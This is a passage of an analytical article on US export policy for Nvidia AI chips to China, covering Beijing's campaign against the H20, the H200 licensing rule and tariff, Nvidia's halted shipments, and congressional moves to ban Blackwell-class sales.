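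Nvidia repeated its denial on 5 August in a blog post in English and Chinese. It cited the Clipper chip, a 1993 American scheme to give the government access to encrypted phone calls, as proof that built-in back doors were a mistake. *警惕!芯片安装“后门”,招数不少* (马 and 武, 2025), a Global Times article dated 12 August, used the same example against Nvidia, as evidence that American intelligence agencies had put back doors in chips before.

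The best-known attack on Nvidia's H20 chip came on Sunday 10 August from Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV. Reuters' *Nvidia H20 chips ‘unsafe for China’, says Chinese state media* (2025) quotes its conclusion that when a chip is "neither environmentally friendly, nor advanced, nor safe", consumers "certainly have the option not to buy it". Yuyuan Tantian's article appeared a day before Trump's news conference, so it was not a reply to his Blackwell remark.

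### The advice not to buy

Alongside the public campaign, Chinese authorities were privately discouraging companies from using the H20. Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported on 12 August that officials had sent notices to a range of firms "over the past few weeks". The guidance was strongest against using the chips for government and national-security work, whether by state enterprises or private companies. The "pivot" in the headline refers to Trump's earlier decision to let the H20 back into China, not to his comments the day before the report.

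Semafor's *Beijing warns against buying Nvidia’s H20 chips* (2025) combined the private notices with the media attacks. It reported that China had urged companies to avoid the chips, "claiming they are of poor quality" and possibly unsafe. The quality complaint matches Yuyuan Tantian's article. Semafor also said the advice came after the 15 percent deal, though the notices began going out before anyone reported the deal.

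On 13 August, Reuters asked Foreign Ministry spokesperson Lin Jian about the notices. He neither confirmed nor denied the report, answering, "I am not familiar with what you mentioned" (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Remarks on August 13, 2025*, 2025).

Later in August the Financial Times reported that some senior Chinese leaders had found Lutnick's comments "insulting". Engadget's *China reportedly discouraged purchase of NVIDIA AI chips* names the internet regulator, the National Development and Reform Commission (the economic planning agency), and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology as the three agencies that then stepped up the push for Chinese chips. Their notices followed Lutnick's mid-July remarks, but China had been trying to replace foreign chips for years, so the remarks probably sped up the effort rather than caused it.

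### Security, bargaining or protection?

Beijing's security concern had a real basis, because American politicians were proposing to track exported chips. Bill Foster, a sponsor of the Chip Security Act, which Congress had not passed, also wanted to stop unlicensed chips from starting up. Liu Xinran, a researcher at the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, told the Global Times that outsiders could not quickly check the H20 for back doors because most of its design was secret and its key software was closed. This made Nvidia's denial hard to verify, but the accusation also rested on what the chip might contain, and the regulator's statement cited no test of an H20.

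Security concerns also cannot explain complaints that the H20 was outdated and used too much energy, which make more sense as arguments to customers. *China’s Nvidia pushback is only just beginning*, a 12 August Reuters column, suggested that the campaign was aimed at China's technology giants, including Tencent and ByteDance, which were applying to buy H20s. These companies had commercial reasons to prefer Nvidia. In *China can buy Nvidia H20 chips again* (Lim, 2025), Ray Wang of the advisory firm Futurum Group said that Nvidia offered better software and networking, and that Huawei competed with the tech giants in cloud computing and AI models. He questioned whether Alibaba or Tencent would want to depend on Huawei for their most important computing resources.

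The government had to push large buyers toward Chinese chips if they would not choose them on their own. Analysts told Domino Theory that industrial policy mattered as much as national security in the advice against the H20. The economic planners and the industry ministry were involved, which supports this, since neither agency's main job is cybersecurity. Some of the Chinese experts warning about back doors also favoured domestic chips for other reasons. Zhou Hongyi, founder of the security company Qihoo 360, told the Global Times that hiding a back door in a chip's driver software would be easy. In July he had said that his company had recently bought chips only from Huawei, and that Chinese chips would improve only if people used them.

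There is less evidence that Beijing was bargaining for better Nvidia chips. Criticizing the H20 would have been a sensible way to ask for a stronger chip, and ThePrint's *China doesn’t trust Nvidia chips* describes one post on the social media site Weibo that proposed admitting the chips Washington banned and restricting the ones it approved, but a Weibo user does not speak for the government. China's commerce ministry had flatly denied that Washington lifted the H20 ban at China's request. In the trade talks, China reportedly asked for easier access to high-bandwidth memory, because American controls on it limited the ability of Huawei and other Chinese companies to make AI chips. Lin would not confirm that report. If the report was right, Beijing cared more about making its own chips than about buying a better Nvidia one.

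Protecting Chinese chipmakers therefore seems to best explain the campaign's breadth, while the security concern helps explain its timing and why the advice was strictest for government work. Neither motive gave Beijing much reason to welcome Trump's weakened Blackwell. A stronger chip would have addressed the complaint that the H20 was outdated, but it would have been an even more tempting alternative to Huawei's products, and the American tracking proposals would have applied to it too. Chinese companies would still have been buying a chip that Washington had deliberately made worse. However, Konstantin Pilz of RAND told Domino Theory that China could not yet turn down all of Nvidia's high-end chips, and the Reuters column concluded that China had little choice for the time being.

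## What became of the idea?

Nvidia never got permission to sell China the B30A, the half-strength Blackwell that came closest to what Trump had described. Trump instead approved sales of the older H200 chips, but China kept most of them out. By early December 2026 Congress was close to banning the sale of Blackwell-class chips to China, although Trump had said two weeks earlier that Nvidia could sell them there in two or three years.

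### What Nvidia wanted to sell

Nvidia was working on a Blackwell chip for China well before Trump mentioned one. In May 2025 Reuters reported that the company would soon start mass production of a chip priced at $6,500 to $8,000, compared with $10,000 to $12,000 for the H20. The price would be lower because the chip used ordinary graphics memory and did not use TSMC's most advanced packaging. This appears to have been the RTX6000D, which has a memory bandwidth of about 1.4 terabytes a second, 83 percent below the B300's 8 terabytes. Nvidia designed the chip to stay within the export limits, so it did not need an exception from Trump.

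The B30A did depend on one. It had half the power of a B300, which put it just within Trump's range. Another report in August described a version with about 80 percent of standard performance, a smaller cut than Trump had asked for. If it was based on a B300, its TPP would have been at least 43,000, or nine times the main export limit.

Huang was careful in public and did not confirm any percentage. On 22 August, when he described his new product for China, he said that Nvidia was talking to the government and that it was too soon to know the result. On 27 August he told investors that bringing Blackwell to China was "a real possibility", and the next day he told Fox Business that the discussions would take a while.

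### Trump changes his mind, or his advisers change it

On 29 October 2025, Trump told reporters that he might raise Blackwell with Xi Jinping when they met in South Korea. After the meeting on 30 October, he said that they had discussed chips, but "we're not talking about the Blackwell". He said China would deal with Nvidia directly and the US government would act as a kind of referee.

In a CBS interview broadcast on 2 November, Trump said of the most advanced chips that "we will not let anybody have them other than the United States". He can't have meant this literally, since Nvidia had announced two days earlier that it would supply more than 260,000 Blackwells to South Korea. It was also less of a change on China than it sounded, because he had already refused in August to sell China the full Blackwell, and he left open in the interview what he would do about a weakened one.

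In the following days, The Wall Street Journal reported that Trump's senior advisers had opposed the sale before he met Xi, among them Secretary of State Marco Rubio, Trade Representative Jamieson Greer and Lutnick. Lutnick had defended the H20 sales in July, but on the ground that the H20 was only Nvidia's fourth-best chip, an argument that would not have worked for a B30A.

The Information, a technology news site, then reported that the White House had told federal agencies it would not allow Nvidia to sell the B30A to China. According to its sources, Nvidia had already given samples to several Chinese customers and was reworking the design in the hope that the White House would change its mind. Both reports relied on unnamed people, but they fit the public record. The White House press secretary had said on 4 November that the administration was not interested in selling Blackwell to China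 "at this time", and Trump left Blackwell out of the deal he announced a month later.

### An older chip instead of a weaker one

On 8 December Trump announced on social media that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China, with 25 percent going to the United States. He said Xi had responded positively. He wrote that Blackwell and its successor, Rubin, were not "part of this Deal". A source told Reuters that officials saw the H200 as a compromise between selling China Blackwells and selling it no American chips, which they thought would help Huawei.

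The H200 is an ordinary product that Nvidia also sold in the United States, so nobody had to decide how much performance to remove. It was already weaker than a Blackwell chip because it was older. It has the same arithmetic speed as the H100, for a TPP of about 15,800, and a memory bandwidth of 4.8 terabytes a second.

The chip Trump approved instead, the H200, still falls within his August range of 30 to 50 percent off when compared with the weakest Blackwell, the B100. Its TPP is 44 percent lower and its memory bandwidth is 40 percent lower. Compared with a B300, its TPP is more than 70 percent lower. The H200 has a little over half the B30A's TPP but about 20 percent more memory bandwidth, so the B30A would have been the bigger concession for training, but not necessarily for running finished models.

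### The January 2026 rule

The Commerce Department turned the decision into a licensing rule in January 2026. The rule let officials review H200 applications individually, subject to security conditions, according to a Reuters story in Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Under the 2023 rule, officials had presumed they would refuse applications.

The new policy reportedly applies to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Whether a weakened Blackwell would have qualified depends on the starting chip. The bandwidth column in the table assumes that Nvidia would have cut memory bandwidth by the same percentage as arithmetic speed.

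| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth, gigabytes a second | Below both reported ceilings? |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | 15,800 | 4,800 | Yes |
| B100, 50 percent off | 14,000 | 4,000 | Yes |
| B100, 30 percent off | 19,600 | 5,600 | Yes |
| B200, 50 percent off | 18,000 | 4,000 | Yes |
| B200, 30 percent off | 25,200 | 5,600 | No |
| B300, 50 percent off | 27,000 to 30,000 | 4,000 | No |
| B300, 30 percent off | 37,800 to 42,000 | 5,600 | No |

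A half-strength B100 would have scored well below the ceiling of 21,000, but Nvidia would have had to cut a B300's score by 61 to 65 percent, rather than half, to get under it. Nvidia might have avoided this by disabling 4-bit arithmetic altogether, because the B30A's 8-bit score of 18,000 was below the ceiling.

The reduced Blackwell chip would probably have failed another condition. The rule caps sales to China at half the volume the company sells to American customers. If officials apply that cap to each product separately, a chip made only for China has a quota of zero. The other conditions include testing by an independent laboratory in the United States, proof that American buyers have enough supply, and a ban on military use. All of them suit a chip that already has an American market, like the H200, better than the special export model Trump described.

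Falling below the ceilings also only gets an exporter a hearing. The department can still refuse the licence.

### The 15 percent payment

The revenue-share deal that had prompted the original question had almost no effect. In a quarterly filing at the end of August 2025, Nvidia said it had received some H20 licences but had made no sales under them. Officials had told the company they expected "15% or more" of the revenue, but the government had not published a regulation requiring it.

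Nvidia thought at the time that it might ship $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s in the following quarter if political problems eased. The government's 15 percent share would have been $300 million to $750 million. Actual H20 sales for the quarter were about $50 million, so the government's share could not have been more than about $7.5 million, and there was no published rule for collecting it.

The government collected its 25 percent on the H200 differently, through a tariff. Nvidia shipped the chips from Taiwan to the United States, where the government charged the tariff, and then on to China. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) calls this route a "loophole" in the ban on advanced chip sales. The route also seems to answer the constitutional objection to the 15 percent, since a tariff is formally a tax on imports, even when the goods are only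 passing through.

The tariff brought in substantial revenue, at least briefly. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed Hopper chips in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. If the 25 percent tariff applied to the full sale price, it would have raised $600 million from those sales.

### China keeps the chips out

Nvidia needed Beijing's approval as well as Washington's. In August 2025, Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying the H20. In September, the Financial Times reported that the internet regulator had told large technology companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX6000D, the weak Blackwell chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with US export rules. In November, Reuters reported that Beijing had told state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips. In January 2026, around the time the Commerce Department published its rule, Reuters reported that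 Chinese customs officials had been refusing to let the H200 into the country.

The restrictions later loosened slightly. Washington approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. According to the Reuters story in Ya Libnan, several large internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s by November 2026, while some 600,000 more sat in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large-scale imports.

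These figures roughly agree with Nvidia's accounts. Hopper chips were estimated to cost $30,000 to $40,000 each in 2024. At those prices, $2.4 billion buys 60,000 to 80,000 chips, which is plausible for a handful of companies taking about 10,000 each. The chips in Hong Kong would be worth at least $18 billion, so few of them can have been part of that quarter's sales.

Beijing's treatment of the H200 also helps to explain its earlier complaints. The H200 has almost seven times the TPP of the H20, which Chinese state media had mocked as weak in August 2025. Beijing restricted the H200 anyway, at a time when Chinese companies needed more computing power. One would expect this if Beijing's main aim was to protect Chinese chipmakers, and it suggests that a weakened Blackwell would have met the same resistance.

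### Nvidia stops shipping

On 17 November 2026 Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors that the company was "no longer shipping licenced Hopper data centre products to China". It had also left such sales out of its forecast (Betz, 2026, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*). Kress did not give a reason or say whether the halt was permanent.

Kress was in charge because Huang had resigned the week before, over allegations that included a relationship with Alice Huang, a businesswoman whom US authorities suspected of spying for China. The government had also issued new export rules the day before the earnings call. Nvidia already had reason enough to stop shipping H200s before either event, because its customers couldn't import them. Reuters had reported on the pile of chips in Hong Kong on 5 November. American politics may still have affected the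 timing. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) quotes Nvidia's new chair, Harvey Jones, as saying the board recognised that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace".

### "In two years or three years"

Trump spoke about Blackwell again that same week. While in Shenzhen for the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit, he told Fox News that he would let Nvidia sell the chip to China "in two years or three years". ChinaTechNews's *Trump says Nvidia could sell Blackwell chips to China in three years* (2026) quotes his reason: "You can now sell Blackwells because they'll have something else". By "they" he meant Nvidia, which was already working on a successor.

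This differed from his August 2025 proposal. Trump was now talking about Blackwells in general, with no percentage taken off, and the delay would put the buyer at a disadvantage. The H200 decision had followed the same logic. He had also shortened the wait from the five years he gave in 2025 to two or three, which, counted from Shenzhen, would end between November 2028 and November 2029.

Most of that period falls after Trump's term ends in January 2029. He seemed to know this, since he added the condition "if I were here". Even at the early end, he would have only about two months to approve the sale himself.

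Less than two weeks later he sounded firmer. Times of Oman's *Trump praises Nvidia CEO Huang, rules out China getting Blackwell chips* (2026), published on 30 November, reported that he had ruled out Blackwell for China while praising two upcoming Nvidia chips that would surpass it. The two statements are compatible if he meant that China could not have Blackwell now. EconoTimes' *Trump Says Two Forthcoming Nvidia Chips Will Surpass Blackwell* (2026) points out that his comments on the new chips did not establish an official export policy. Neither did his remarks in Shenzhen, which led to no rule or licence.

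### Congress moves to decide for him

The AI Overwatch Act would take part of the decision away from the president. Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican and the act's main sponsor in the Senate, got it into the Senate's version of the annual defence bill in July 2026, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, which makes it a good place to attach measures that might fail alone. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) records that by mid-October the full House had passed its own version of the bill, while the Senate's had only cleared the Armed Services Committee.

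Banks had tried something similar a year earlier with the Gain AI Act. Nvidia lobbied against it with White House support, and negotiators dropped it from the 2025 defence bill. The scandal around Huang made the same outcome less likely this time. On 12 November, the day Reuters reported that he would step down, House Speaker Mike Johnson said there was growing agreement in Congress on limiting chip exports to China, according to The Korea Times' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026).

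The last obstacle was Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee. On 3 December he signalled support for the chip bills for the first time, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026) writes in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include three of them in the defense bill: the AI Overwatch Act; the Chip Security Act, the chip-tracking bill from 2025; and the MATCH Act, which would restrict sales of chipmaking machines.

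Scott gave his approval shortly before his committee questioned Huang, who was by then chief executive again. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) shows that the senators asked mostly about smuggling, especially about Megaspeed, a Singapore company that had bought Nvidia chips. Huang conceded that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it", according to *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026). He said he had not believed that Megaspeed was sending chips to China, and that he had never given Alice Huang confidential information.

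In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) was cautious on exports, telling the committee that America should always get "the most advanced chips first" and have access to more of them than any other country. That position is compatible with selling China a chip once it is no longer the best, which is roughly what Trump had proposed in Shenzhen. Banks was unimpressed by Huang's new tone, saying Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against his earlier bill, "and now you're saying you're for it?"

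As Faisal describes it, the AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of "Blackwell-calibre" chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. If the bill became law at the end of December 2026, the minimum ban would run until about the middle of 2028. Trump's two years end in November 2028, so the ban could expire before the earliest date he gave.

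A Blackwell with 30 to 50 percent taken off is a harder case because it might not count as "Blackwell-calibre". If the final text sets a performance limit somewhere above the H200, a B100 at half performance could fall below it and a B300 at half performance above it, much as they do under the January rule. Any weakened version that escaped the ban could still face the 30-day review. On 4 December the final text was not yet public, though Bloomberg expected it within days. The Banking Committee has asked Lutnick to appear on 17 December and has authorised a subpoena in case he refuses.
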